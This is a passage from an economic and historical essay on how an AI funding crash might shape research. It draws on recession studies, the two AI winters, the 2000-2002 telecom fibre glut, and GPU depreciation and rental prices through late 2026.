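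The tilt was about twice as strong in industries whose share prices closely follow the business cycle. In the 2019 version, it was also about twice as strong among companies with investment-grade credit ratings, which lenders consider fairly safe, as among those with riskier ratings. That fits the prediction about companies short of money, but fewer than half of the observations had a rating. Manso and colleagues keep the result for cyclical industries in the abstract of the published version but no longer mention financial constraints, so the credit-rating result deserves less weight. Even companies with risky ratings seem to have explored slightly more in slumps.

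The main results leave out any company in a year when it filed no patents. A company that closed its laboratory in a recession would therefore disappear from the data, even though it should count as one that stopped exploring.

### New to the company or new to everyone

A carmaker's first battery patent counts as exploration in this measure, even if many other companies already make batteries. In *Sailing in all Winds*, Silvestri, Riccaboni and Della Malva (2018) came closer to measuring radical research by looking at how unusual a patent's combination of technologies was among all inventors. For each pair of technologies in a patent, they compared how often inventors had combined the two in the previous five years with how often the pair would occur by chance. One of their examples is an Agilent Technologies patent that combined database maintenance with a method for pairing strands of nucleic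 acid.

A study of 166,168 patents from 1,076 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2000 found that patents were more unusual when the company's industry was doing well, which looks like the opposite of what Manso and colleagues found.

Neither of the study's main comparisons is conclusive. One compares individual patents without controlling for the company, so it may partly reflect differences between industries (semiconductor makers file the most unusual patents of any sector). The other follows each company over time but adds up the unusualness of all its patents, so the total tends to rise when the company files more. When Silvestri and colleagues counted only combinations that nobody had patented before, the link with booms was much weaker.

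The two studies could also both be right. In a slump, a company might look for customers in fields that are new to it but familiar to others, while trying fewer things that nobody has done before. An AI company doing this might adapt its existing models for factory robots or defence work and stop looking for an alternative to those models. Manso and colleagues would count the move as exploration, but it would do little for radical research.

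Unusual patents from downturns had more influence than those from booms. Later inventors cited them more, and they added more to the company's market value, although Silvestri and colleagues warn that valuable companies may produce more unusual patents. The researchers suspect that unusual patents drew more citations in downturns because they were scarcer and had fewer competitors. Companies may also have kept only their most promising unusual projects, but the study did not test this.

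### Companies that had to refinance in 2008

Patents record only the research that succeeded. *Research and/or Development?* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2024) uses US census surveys in which companies report their spending on research, which seeks new knowledge, separately from their spending on development, which uses existing knowledge to make better products.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe studied about 1,100 listed companies during the 2008 financial crisis. Some had large long-term debts falling due that year and little cash to repay them, so they had to borrow when loans were scarce and expensive. When the debts fell due depended mostly on when the companies had taken them on, which had little to do with their research plans for 2008. Mezzanotti and Simcoe compared these companies with others in the same narrow industry that had less debt coming due relative to their cash.

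For each one-standard-deviation increase in this refinancing need, companies cut R&D by about 8%. Research spending fell by 14% and development spending by 1.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Research accounted for about four-fifths of the cut, even though development takes about three-quarters of R&D money in the United States. Two-thirds of the savings came from staff costs, and spending did not rebound the following year. Over the next three to five years, the affected companies' patents received 16 to 19% fewer citations in total.

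Companies in the life sciences and chemicals largely escaped, but computing companies did not.

Competition may explain why development survived. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that a company did cut its development spending when companies with similar technologies also had to refinance. They infer that companies normally protect development because they fear falling behind a rival. Stopping research is less immediately dangerous, since the loss may not appear for years. Leading AI laboratories also compete closely, so they would have the same reason to protect their next model.

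### What happened to inventors

The Great Depression cut off finance for much longer than the 2008 crisis did. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2023) uses a century of American patents to compare areas that the Depression hit hard with areas it hit less. In the harder-hit areas, patenting by independent inventors fell sharply and stayed low, mostly because they had lost access to finance. The decline was larger among young and inexperienced inventors and for low-quality patents.

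Large companies, by contrast, became more innovative. Babina and colleagues found that this increase, too, was strongest among young and inexperienced inventors. An earlier version of the study, *Crisis Innovation*, attributes part of the change to inventors who moved into companies and, over the long run, produced higher-impact patents there. It found fewer patents after the shock but no visible fall in later citations.

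The Depression therefore seems to have reduced the number of inventions more than their quality, and it moved research into large organisations. In later recessions, however, startups' patents became less influential. Perhaps independent inventors in the 1930s could move to corporate laboratories that were still hiring. A crash that hit both large and small AI companies would leave researchers with fewer places to go.

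Some companies also suffered in the Depression. Nanda and Nicholas, in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that companies produced fewer and weaker innovations where banks were in trouble, particularly research-intensive companies in industries that needed a lot of capital. Technology as a whole kept advancing because enough research-intensive companies were in counties with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital. AI needs a great deal of capital and relies on a small group of companies and lenders, so it has less of the variety that limited the damage in the 1930s.

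Inventors also become less productive in downturns because their household finances deteriorate, according to a 2018 paper by Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend that Manso and colleagues cite. A company could therefore keep every project funded and still get less from its staff. AI researchers with most of their savings in their employer's shares would be vulnerable to this if the share price fell.

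### Does cash explain the difference?

These results could fit together if companies with cash explore during a bust and companies that depend on outside money cannot.

There is good evidence that dependence on outside money hurts research. In 2008 the research cuts came mostly from companies that already had high debt or little cash, while those with more to spare absorbed the shock. *Did financial frictions stifle R&D investment in Europe during the great recession?* describes a similar pattern after the 2008 crisis and the euro-area debt crisis of 2012. Silvestri and colleagues cite research on French companies by Philippe Aghion and others, in which R&D rose and fell with the business cycle at companies that relied on outside capital and had little collateral.

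There is less evidence that companies with cash explore more than usual. Besides the credit ratings in the 2019 paper, the most relevant result comes from Vukotić and colleagues, who used the stock market's reaction to newly granted patents to measure news about valuable technology. After good news, companies with plenty of cash and little debt increased their investment and R&D most, especially in recessions, while heavily indebted companies reduced theirs. This suggests that financially strong companies pursue good opportunities during a slump, but it doesn't show that slumps make them search for new ones.

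The same study suggests that companies needing outside money can still explore, since those that had trouble selling new shares increased investment the most. Vukotić and colleagues think this is because such companies tend to do a lot of R&D, and news of patents makes it easier for them to raise money. An AI laboratory with visible results might likewise keep its investors in a crash, but one with an unusual idea and no results yet would find that harder.

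Mezzanotti and Simcoe conclude that other forces "overshadowed" any incentive to explore in 2008. But they compared companies within the same industry, so their estimates leave out any effect of weak demand shared by all of them and cannot rule out extra exploration at the companies with cash. The average company in their sample spent 15% less on R&D that year than it had planned, which makes a widespread increase in exploration unlikely. Cash probably protects research in a bust, and may shift it slightly towards new fields.

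Whether companies with cash explore more during a bust should depend on what caused it. In Manso and colleagues' model, companies explore because current sales are weak and they expect sales to recover. If investors abandoned AI while customers kept buying, moving an engineer to exploratory work would cost as much in lost sales as before, and the company would have less money to pay for it. A hyperscaler with enough cash could continue its research, but it would have no new reason to explore.

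If customers stopped buying, engineers and chips would be idle, so exploring would cost little. But the company would explore only if it also expected customers to return. In the invented example, a company that expected the slump to last through the following year would value the gain from exploring at 3.2, less than the cost of 4, and would keep refining what it already had.

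## The two earlier collapses of AI funding

The two AI winters, which popular histories date to 1974–80 and 1987–93, happened because funders lost faith in the technology. In most of the downturns that economists have studied, by contrast, research suffered as the whole economy slowed. Governments, above all the American military, were among the main funders of AI during the winters, so a few officials could change what the field worked on.

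### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of the country's university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI work when it asked Sir James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. He finished his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973), in 1972, and the council published it the next year. He described it as a lay person's view, formed over two months of reading and talking to researchers.

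According to the Royal Society (2025), James Lighthill thought that factory automation had brought real gains and that computers had helped psychologists and neurologists. But he saw little value in the ambitious work that tried to combine these two areas into a general science of machine intelligence, and he was especially harsh about robotics.

The historian Jon Agar notes in *What is science for?* (2020) that many people have blamed the report for the sharp slowdown in British AI research that followed, but he also found that the council had steered Lighthill towards its preferred conclusions. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), a column in Communications of the ACM. He says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important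 centre for AI. If so, Michie would probably have lost the money whatever Lighthill had written.

As with startups in a bust, the most ambitious work suffered most and practical projects kept their support. But the council made these cuts because it had decided that general AI was a poor use of money, not because it had run out. It could have made the same decision with a growing budget.

### ARPA asks for results

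ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together. It gave most of the money to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or a list of promised results.

That arrangement ended in stages. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding basic research with no direct military use. Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the Defense Department kept the policies it had adopted to comply, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the agency commissioned and then stopped funding. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to the agency's name, making it DARPA.

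George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became director in 1975, made every applicant answer the same six questions, including what the milestones were and how he would know the work was progressing. By his account, a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to give good people money without asking questions, and he replied that this was irresponsible.

The conditions attached to the money changed more than the amount. Heilmeier held the budget of DARPA's computing office flat. The share of that budget going to basic research fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to 42% by 1980. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford lost little of their DARPA money but had to produce more interim reports and more tangible results. The Stanford Research Institute did worse because it had committed heavily to robotics,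 and DARPA moved money out of that area.

Speech recognition is the clearest case of research that lost its funding. In 1971 DARPA began spending $3 million a year on it, planning to continue for ten years. The target for the first five was a system that recognised 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came closest and may have beaten the target, but there was no full agreement beforehand on how to run the tests. Some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the second five years.

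The most successful speech recognition method survived because a company wanted it. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, had written a program that used the probability that one word would follow another, while most of their colleagues tried to give computers an understanding of grammar and context. They joined IBM in 1975, shortly before DARPA withdrew its funding. IBM, which was looking for new uses for its mainframes and did not think of this work as AI, kept a speech group going under Fred Jelinek.

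Haigh argues that the 1970s were not an AI winter. The main professional group for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a weak measure, since joining a society is inexpensive and doesn't fund a laboratory. Still, it is plausible, as Haigh suggests, that the decade is remembered as a winter because the cuts hit a few famous laboratories whose members later wrote the memoirs.

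There is little sign that the first winter slowed the field as a whole, but it did change what researchers worked on. They had to show that their work was useful, and some younger researchers were already turning to programs that solved narrow practical problems. These "expert systems" became the basis of the next boom.

### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

An expert system applies rules that programmers have written down after interviewing a specialist. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built between 1972 and 1980, diagnosed blood infections this way. XCON, which began with 480 rules, worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

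Investors and large companies followed. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports estimates of about $1 billion in commercial investment in 1985 alone. Some firms sold "shells", which were expert systems without the rules, so that customers could add their own. Others sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used.

Fear of Japan led Western governments to spend more on AI. In the early 1980s the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had helped invent expert systems and cofounded three companies, campaigned for a huge American response. DARPA launched Strategic Computing in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Britain and the European Community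 also started programmes. According to the National Research Council, US federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Funding for basic research nearly doubled, from $44 million to $86 million, while funding for applied research tripled, raising its share of the total from 58% to 69%.

Some researchers expected trouble, and at a 1984 conference Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation project failed, every startup collapsed, and "you can't get money for anything connected with AI." He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

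Much of the second collapse happened within a few years. Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), explains that companies bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, then had to hire other scarce specialists to maintain the rules. By 1989 Digital needed 59 technical staff for this maintenance. The systems also could not learn, and they were unreliable on any case slightly outside their rules. Meanwhile, Sun Microsystems and others were selling general-purpose workstations that did the same work as Lisp machines for far less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

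Investors and suppliers lost money first. Teknowledge, which sold tools for building expert systems and had General Motors among its investors, delivered its main DARPA project late and without much of its planned ability. It closed its research division when the contract ran out, and the rest of the company went back to consulting and custom software. A competitor, IntelliCorp, lost the leader of its DARPA project to Stanford in 1987. The remaining researchers each worked on their own part of the problem, and nobody made the parts work together. Both companies survived for years, but they stopped pursuing a general-purpose expert system.

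Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the conversational computers its planners had wanted. DARPA had started cutting its AI programmes in 1987, so the Japanese failure came too late to cause the American cuts.

### What DARPA cut and what it kept

Strategic Computing went through two rounds of cuts for different reasons. The first came in 1986, when Congress was trying to reduce the federal deficit. Between January and July that year, the budget of DARPA's computing office fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million, and the office's share of Strategic Computing fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. The programme's AI budget fell by only 8%, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and recovered the following year, while the budget for new computer designs fell by more than a third.

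The managers in charge of AI spread their cuts across all their projects, so that Carnegie Mellon, for example, received one self-driving vehicle instead of five. By contrast, Stephen Squires, who ran the computer-design programme, cut prototypes of new machines by less than 4% and everything else by 86%, including most work on the software that would have made the machines useful. He also cancelled two unusual designs at Columbia University. Some insiders blame these cuts for the programme's failure to achieve more.

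The second round of cuts was based on a judgement about AI. Jacob Schwartz, a New York University mathematician and computer scientist, took over the computing office in late 1987. He thought that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming in narrow areas, and that no amount of money would produce the missing ideas. He compared pursuing AI to rowing to the moon. His office's combined spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems dropped from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Schwartz also ended the project to build a self-driving military vehicle.

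While cutting expert systems, Schwartz gave more money to speech recognition, which DARPA had revived in 1984 and which was making measurable progress, and to the Carnegie Mellon group working on self-driving vehicles. He also started small programmes in machine learning and in neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. Neural networks were much more radical than expert systems. Most of the money he could move, however, went to parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors.

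Elsewhere in DARPA, pressure for results made research more conservative. One of Strategic Computing's main projects was the Pilot's Associate, an assistant for fighter pilots. A team led by Lockheed gave a successful demonstration in March 1988. Shortly afterwards, DARPA told the air force to stop experimenting and build a version that could run on available computers in an existing aircraft. The engineers chose a safer design, and no version had entered service by the end of the 1990s.

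### What survived on small budgets

Neural networks had fallen out of favour in AI well before the second crash. A 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simplest kind could recognise only a limited range of patterns. By the 1980s AI textbooks had largely stopped covering neural networks, and one popular textbook from 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. Most AI funding in the 1980s therefore went to a rival approach, in which programmers wrote the knowledge in by hand.

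The method that revived neural networks appeared in 1986, the year attendance at AI conferences peaked. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers, a type the 1969 criticism did not cover. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton soon left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence. A group at AT&T's Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits using samples from the Postal Service, and by 1996 the group's software was reading cheques commercially. But neural networks remained a minor subject until the 2010s.

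Probabilistic methods became respectable sooner. In the mid-1980s Judea Pearl of the University of California began developing Bayesian networks, which link beliefs by probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. His 1988 book on them and IBM's speech work led many researchers away from systems that treated every statement as either true or false. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in much of the research on human language.

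Speech recognition recovered partly because DARPA had learned from the argument over HARPY. From 1984 its managers and researchers agreed on tests in advance, and groups from several countries took part in yearly evaluations. The best methods spread quickly to every participant and into commercial products. The National Research Council adds that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of methods tried, since a group with a poor score had good reason to copy the winner. A benchmark can therefore protect a field's funding in bad times while making its research more incremental.

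### Safer work or a more open field?

Haigh argues in *Between the Booms* (2024) that AI became more varied after the crash because researchers had lost faith in the approach that had dominated it. Besides the work on probability and neural networks, Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, as insects do, without first making a detailed model of them. Other researchers bred programs by a process similar to natural selection, or simulated living things on computers. Some of this work came to little, which is normal for radical research.

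There is also evidence of a move towards safer work. Senator, reviewing the same period, says funders preferred specific applications such as image understanding to more general approaches. Brooks complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems." Startups went back to consulting, and the Pilot's Associate team abandoned its more experimental design.

The two accounts mostly concern different people. Teknowledge and the contractors on military projects had to satisfy whoever was paying that year, and they became more cautious. Pearl had a university post, while Jelinek and the digit-reading group worked for companies that earned their money elsewhere. Haigh found no evidence that established AI professors left the field in large numbers or that universities stopped teaching it. But grants became harder to get, and between 1991 and 1996 the DARPA budget that included basic AI research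 fell from $35 million to $22 million a year. Scarcer grants left fewer places for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and nobody can say what the people who never entered the field would have worked on.

It is also unclear whether the cuts caused the new variety. Statistical speech recognition, Bayesian networks and the new way of training neural networks all existed before 1987, so the crash did not produce them, though it may have helped them spread. During the boom, a few months of experience with AI could get someone a well-paid job, usually involving expert systems. Once those jobs were gone, a student gave up less by choosing an unfashionable subject, much as a company gives up less by exploring when sales are weak. But expert systems had also failed because of their own flaws, and the alternatives were improving, so researchers might have switched anyway. Two episodes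 are too few to separate these causes.

The startup evidence is therefore a fairly good guide to what happened to organisations that had to raise money during the slump, but a poorer guide to universities and corporate laboratories, where people kept their salaries and could wait. As Senator points out, the cost of training large models has since drawn many researchers from universities into industry. In a crash today, fewer of them would have a job that did not depend on AI.

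### Computers kept improving

The approaches that eventually won also needed far more computing power than anyone had when researchers first proposed them. In the late 1970s the Bakers' program at IBM, which had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, took about an hour to decode one spoken sentence. By 1984 IBM's group could handle 5,000 words reliably, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. In 1997 the Bakers' company sold a program that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words on an ordinary personal computer. IBM and the Bakers had improved the methods, and the price of computing had fallen enormously.

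AI funding had little to do with that fall. Businesses and households bought most computers, and they kept buying them during both winters. The entire American government owned only about 5% of the country's computers by 1975, down from more than half in the 1950s. DARPA supported the design of chips and parallel machines, but Schwartz protected and expanded that work while he cut AI funding.

Cheap computing therefore made up for small grants. As an invented example, suppose the price of computing halves every two years. A neural network researcher who lost half of a computing budget in 1988 could buy as much computing in 1990 as before the cut. A flat budget would buy ten times as much computing in under seven years. A winter could delay such a researcher by a couple of years, but the computers that neural networks needed were coming anyway.

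A leading AI laboratory would be in a different position today. If its compute quadruples every year, it gets a tenfold increase in about twenty months, mostly by spending more. If its budget stopped growing, the same increase would take nearly seven years at the hypothetical rate of price decline. Even that rate might not hold, because AI customers now pay for much of the work of designing better chips. How much slower growth in compute would delay new abilities is a separate question, but a modern laboratory could not rely on office computers to make up the difference.

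Senator draws a more reassuring contrast between Lisp machines and today's AI chips. Small firms made Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, and went out of business when cheaper alternatives arrived. Some of the richest companies in the world now make AI chips, which customers use alongside their other computing equipment. Those companies would probably survive a crash and keep improving their products, though perhaps more slowly.

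The effect would then depend on how much compute a line of research needs. Someone with a neglected idea that needs only a few chips to test would be in much the same position as Hinton was in 1990, short of grants and students but with better hardware each year. A team that needs tens of thousands of chips to test its next idea would have to wait until someone funded them.

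## The telecom and dot-com crash of 2000–2002

During the AI winters, researchers got cheaper computers every year because businesses and households kept buying them. In the late 1990s, investors paid for far more internet cable than anyone needed. Many of the companies that laid it went bankrupt, but the cable stayed in the ground. People who expect an AI crash to leave cheap computing for others often have this case in mind. The crash also hurt companies that had nothing to do with the internet.

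### How the glut arose

Companies laid 100 million miles of optical fibre in two years, at a cost of $35 billion, according to a June 2001 report in the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper. Only 5% of the fibre in the ground was carrying traffic.

The builders had believed a popular claim that internet traffic doubled every three months, or grew sixteenfold each year, when it was really doubling about once a year. They also assumed that the whole network would grow as fast as the internet. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the internet used only 10% of American long-distance capacity at the end of 1997. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, while phone calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. At those rates, total traffic would quadruple in four years, which is about what happened.

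Over the same four years the length of installed fibre grew fivefold, and better equipment at the ends of each strand let it carry 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Many strands were unlikely to be used soon, because a company already laying cable could install 266 strands as cheaply as 24, as the economist Hal Varian told American regulators in 2002.

The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001. Between March 2000 and September 2001, shares in makers of communications equipment fell 86%, according to the Dallas Fed. The network builder 360networks filed for bankruptcy in June 2001, soon after its chief executive denied there was a glut. Global Crossing followed in January 2002 and WorldCom that July.

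People kept using the internet during the crash. Odlyzko found that total revenue from telecom services was still rising and that the real crash was among the suppliers. An AI crash could follow the same pattern, with customers using more AI every year while the companies that built the data centres fail.

### Who got the networks

Other telecom companies bought many of the failed networks for a fraction of what they had cost. A Singapore company took control of Global Crossing in 2003, and in 2004 India's Tata group agreed to buy a global undersea network from Tyco for $130 million. The buyers could wait for traffic to grow because unused fibre lasts for decades. New equipment also increased the capacity of existing fibre, from 625,000 phone calls per strand in 1996 to 150 million by early 2002, at least in a laboratory.

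Cheap fibre did not help everyone straight away because the glut was on long-distance routes, and homes and offices lacked fast local connections to reach them. Light Reading's *Solution for the Fiber Glut* raised the possibility that bankrupt carriers would switch off networks that still worked.

### Sound companies in other fields

Venture firms usually back startups in several industries, so losses in one can affect the others. Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, studied companies outside information technology whose investors also owned stakes in internet startups. After the bubble burst, these companies' chances of raising their next round of funding fell more than those of similar companies whose investors had avoided internet startups.

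Townsend compared investors in the same company and found that those with more money in internet startups were less likely to take part in its next round. Because the company's quality was the same for all of them, this is strong evidence that the investors' losses caused the cuts, and not their choice of worse companies.

In one version of the estimates, when the internet share of investors' past deals was 40 percentage points higher, the rate at which their other companies raised new money fell by roughly a further quarter after the crash.

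Losses on internet startups could reduce a venture firm's funding for its other companies. Suppose a firm has $60 million left and has set aside half for an internet startup and half for a maker of medical devices. If the internet startup fails, the firm could give the device maker all $60 million. But venture firms have to raise new funds every few years, and pension funds and endowments are reluctant to back one that has just lost a lot of money. A firm that expects to raise nothing has to make its $60 million last, so it may give the device maker less than the $30 million it had planned.

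Howell and colleagues read Townsend's result as a sign that companies worth funding died because their investors could not raise money. The economists Gompers and Lerner accepted that a long downturn might leave good companies without funding, but they thought many of the dire predictions were overstated, and they pointed out that money is less effective when investors put too much of it into one sector. However, they were writing soon after the collapse, while Townsend's data run to 2003.

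In an AI crash, a venture firm with heavy losses on large laboratories might stop funding a biotechnology company. It might also drop a small AI startup testing an approach unrelated to language models, even if the causes of the crash had nothing to do with that approach. Radical AI research could therefore lose funding because the projects it was meant to replace have failed.

### What happened to the engineers

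Corning, which makes optical fibre, reportedly laid off 16,000 workers and temporarily stopped production. JDSU, which made components for fibre networks, shrank from about 29,000 employees to 5,000. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* describes the collective knowledge lost with these workers as hard or impossible to recover.

That is a trade magazine's judgement, not a measurement, and the layoffs alone don't show where people went. If telecom engineers' careers suffered like those of the startup engineers in Bai's study, some of their expertise would have gone unused even though the fibre remained. In AI, much of the knowledge about training large models is unpublished, so dispersing a team would lose some of it.

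### How long AI chips stay useful

Kshirsagar objects to the fibre comparison because chips go out of date within a few years. Investors have argued about how long chips last because it affects reported profits. Hyperscalers spread the cost of their chips over five or six years. Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thinks two or three is more realistic, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. He estimated that the companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

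A chip can stop being useful because it breaks or because it is no longer worth running. Breakage seems to be rare. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that one American research cluster replaced six of its 1,056 Nvidia chips, a rate below 1% a year, although it had run the newer chips for only about five months. Google's cloud business retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and they still worked.

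As faster chips push down the price of AI output, an old chip may eventually earn less than it costs to power and cool. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* notes that Nvidia's GB200 answers queries four to five times as fast as the H100, which came out in 2022. Many chips move to easier work before they become unprofitable to run. In a scheme described by SiliconANGLE, a chip trains large models for its first two years, answers customers' queries for the next two, and then handles jobs that aren't urgent.

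So far, old chips have kept their value better than Burry expected. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By September, the hourly rent on the trading platform Ornn was $3.28 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). CoreWeave, which rents out chips, has signed a contract that runs into 2029 for A100s, which were first sold in 2020.

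But these prices come from a shortage. Companies that could not get the newest chips rented older ones, so we can infer little from the prices about what an H100 would earn in a glut. Earlier, when supply was catching up with demand, an index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*.

The chips would still be useful at low rents. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, which costs about 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, repairs and the building add to this, but rents could fall far below $3.28 before an owner with no better use for the chip would switch it off. Burry's argument is about what a chip earns for its owner. A collapse in rents would help someone who wants to run experiments, because they would get more calculations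 per dollar.

A crash would also slow the arrival of newer chips, which would keep old ones competitive for longer. The slowdown might not start for a while, because factories would first fill existing orders. In June, J.P. Morgan expected AI chip shipments to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

Old fibre became more useful as the equipment at its ends improved, and better training methods do something similar for old chips. If methods kept becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year, a three-year-old chip could train a model of a given ability with about one forty-third of the computation needed when the chip was new. But a small laboratory would benefit only from methods it knew about, and the leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

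### The first signs of a glut

Rents for new chips began to fall in November 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10%, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Rents on some multi-year contracts fell 30 to 40% within weeks, according to another Chinese report, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026).

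SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply and does not think demand has weakened. New American export rules also freed about 300 megawatts of capacity that foreign customers had been renting. But some demand may be softening. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) quotes an economist at the payments company Ramp who finds that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending fastest, because cheap models can now do much of the work.

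Computing is not yet cheap. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX is offering new tenants about 50,000 H200 chips that Anthropic no longer wants, at about $5 an hour each. That is 23% below the market rate but more than the $4.56 an hour that an H200 cost in early September.

Rents have also fallen unevenly. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says they are dropping mainly for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast connections between them, and are still rising for large, tightly connected clusters. Musk rents out such clusters, so he has a reason to talk up their price, but the claim makes technical sense. The chips training a large model have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections leave them idle.

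### What would outlast the chips

Amazon depreciates its buildings over as much as 40 years and its servers over five or six. Power infrastructure also lasts. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that new power plants could serve other customers if there was enough demand, and that long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many circumstances. He thinks much of the local equipment that serves only data centres would be mostly unnecessary if the data centres closed. That equipment would keep its value if someone filled the buildings with new chips.

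Published methods and trained models don't wear out. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its trained parameters, can keep running it after the developer fails. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, estimates in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that this costs between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens (short pieces of text) on rented chips in constant use. Few small users could keep a chip constantly busy, so their costs per token would be higher. A closed model would pass to whoever bought its developer, and outside researchers might lose access to it.

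### Who could use cheap chips

Academics would probably gain the most per dollar spent. At September's rent, a $100,000 grant buys about 30,000 hours on an H100, enough to run three or four chips for a year. At 50 cents an hour, the same grant would run 23 chips for a year, which could be enough to test an unusual training method on small models. Academics would still need grants and engineers, and a government that cut its research budget in the same downturn could cancel out the gain.

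Small laboratories have had trouble getting chips at any price. For most of 2026, large laboratories and hyperscalers took nearly all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, because they could borrow more easily. Buyers can now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027, which should help newer laboratories. But if investors withdrew, a laboratory might be unable to pay its researchers even if computing were almost free. A laboratory that had raised money just before the crash would have cash to spend as computing prices fell.

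Some small laboratories would also be sellers. According to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, AI startups are already quietly trying to rent out servers they don't need.

Buying the hardware would be harder than renting it. Owners rarely move a rack of chips once it is installed, and the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell their chip servers in the ordinary course of business, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). After a bankruptcy, lenders would have a say in what happened to the chips, and they might prefer one large tenant to hundreds of small ones.

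Surviving hyperscalers and the richest laboratories could take over whole sites. This has already happened once without a crash. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its others, partly because the chips did not match, and rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Few other organisations had the money to rent the site or the engineers to make it work.

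Hyperscalers might want the buildings and power connections more than the chips. They could then install their own new chips and rent out the old ones cheaply. Universities and small laboratories would get more computing, and the leading companies would get sites to train the next large models.

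## The fall in AI share prices in late 2026

Share prices were already falling when chip rents began to slip in November 2026, and they fell by much more. Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October and had lost 47.5% of their value by 20 November (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, lost 17.9% over the same period. The fall matters for AI research mainly if it changes what companies spend. There was little sign by early December that it had, although most published spending plans date from before the worst of the selling.

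### From the October peak to early December

Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest offering in history, raising more than $93 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*. Investors had hoped it would lift the whole market. The shares, priced at $83, reached $115.10 soon after trading opened but closed the next day at $88.91. Nvidia fell 14% that day, although it had just raised its 2027 revenue forecast. The Nasdaq fell 10% over the week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Croucher (2026) in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*.

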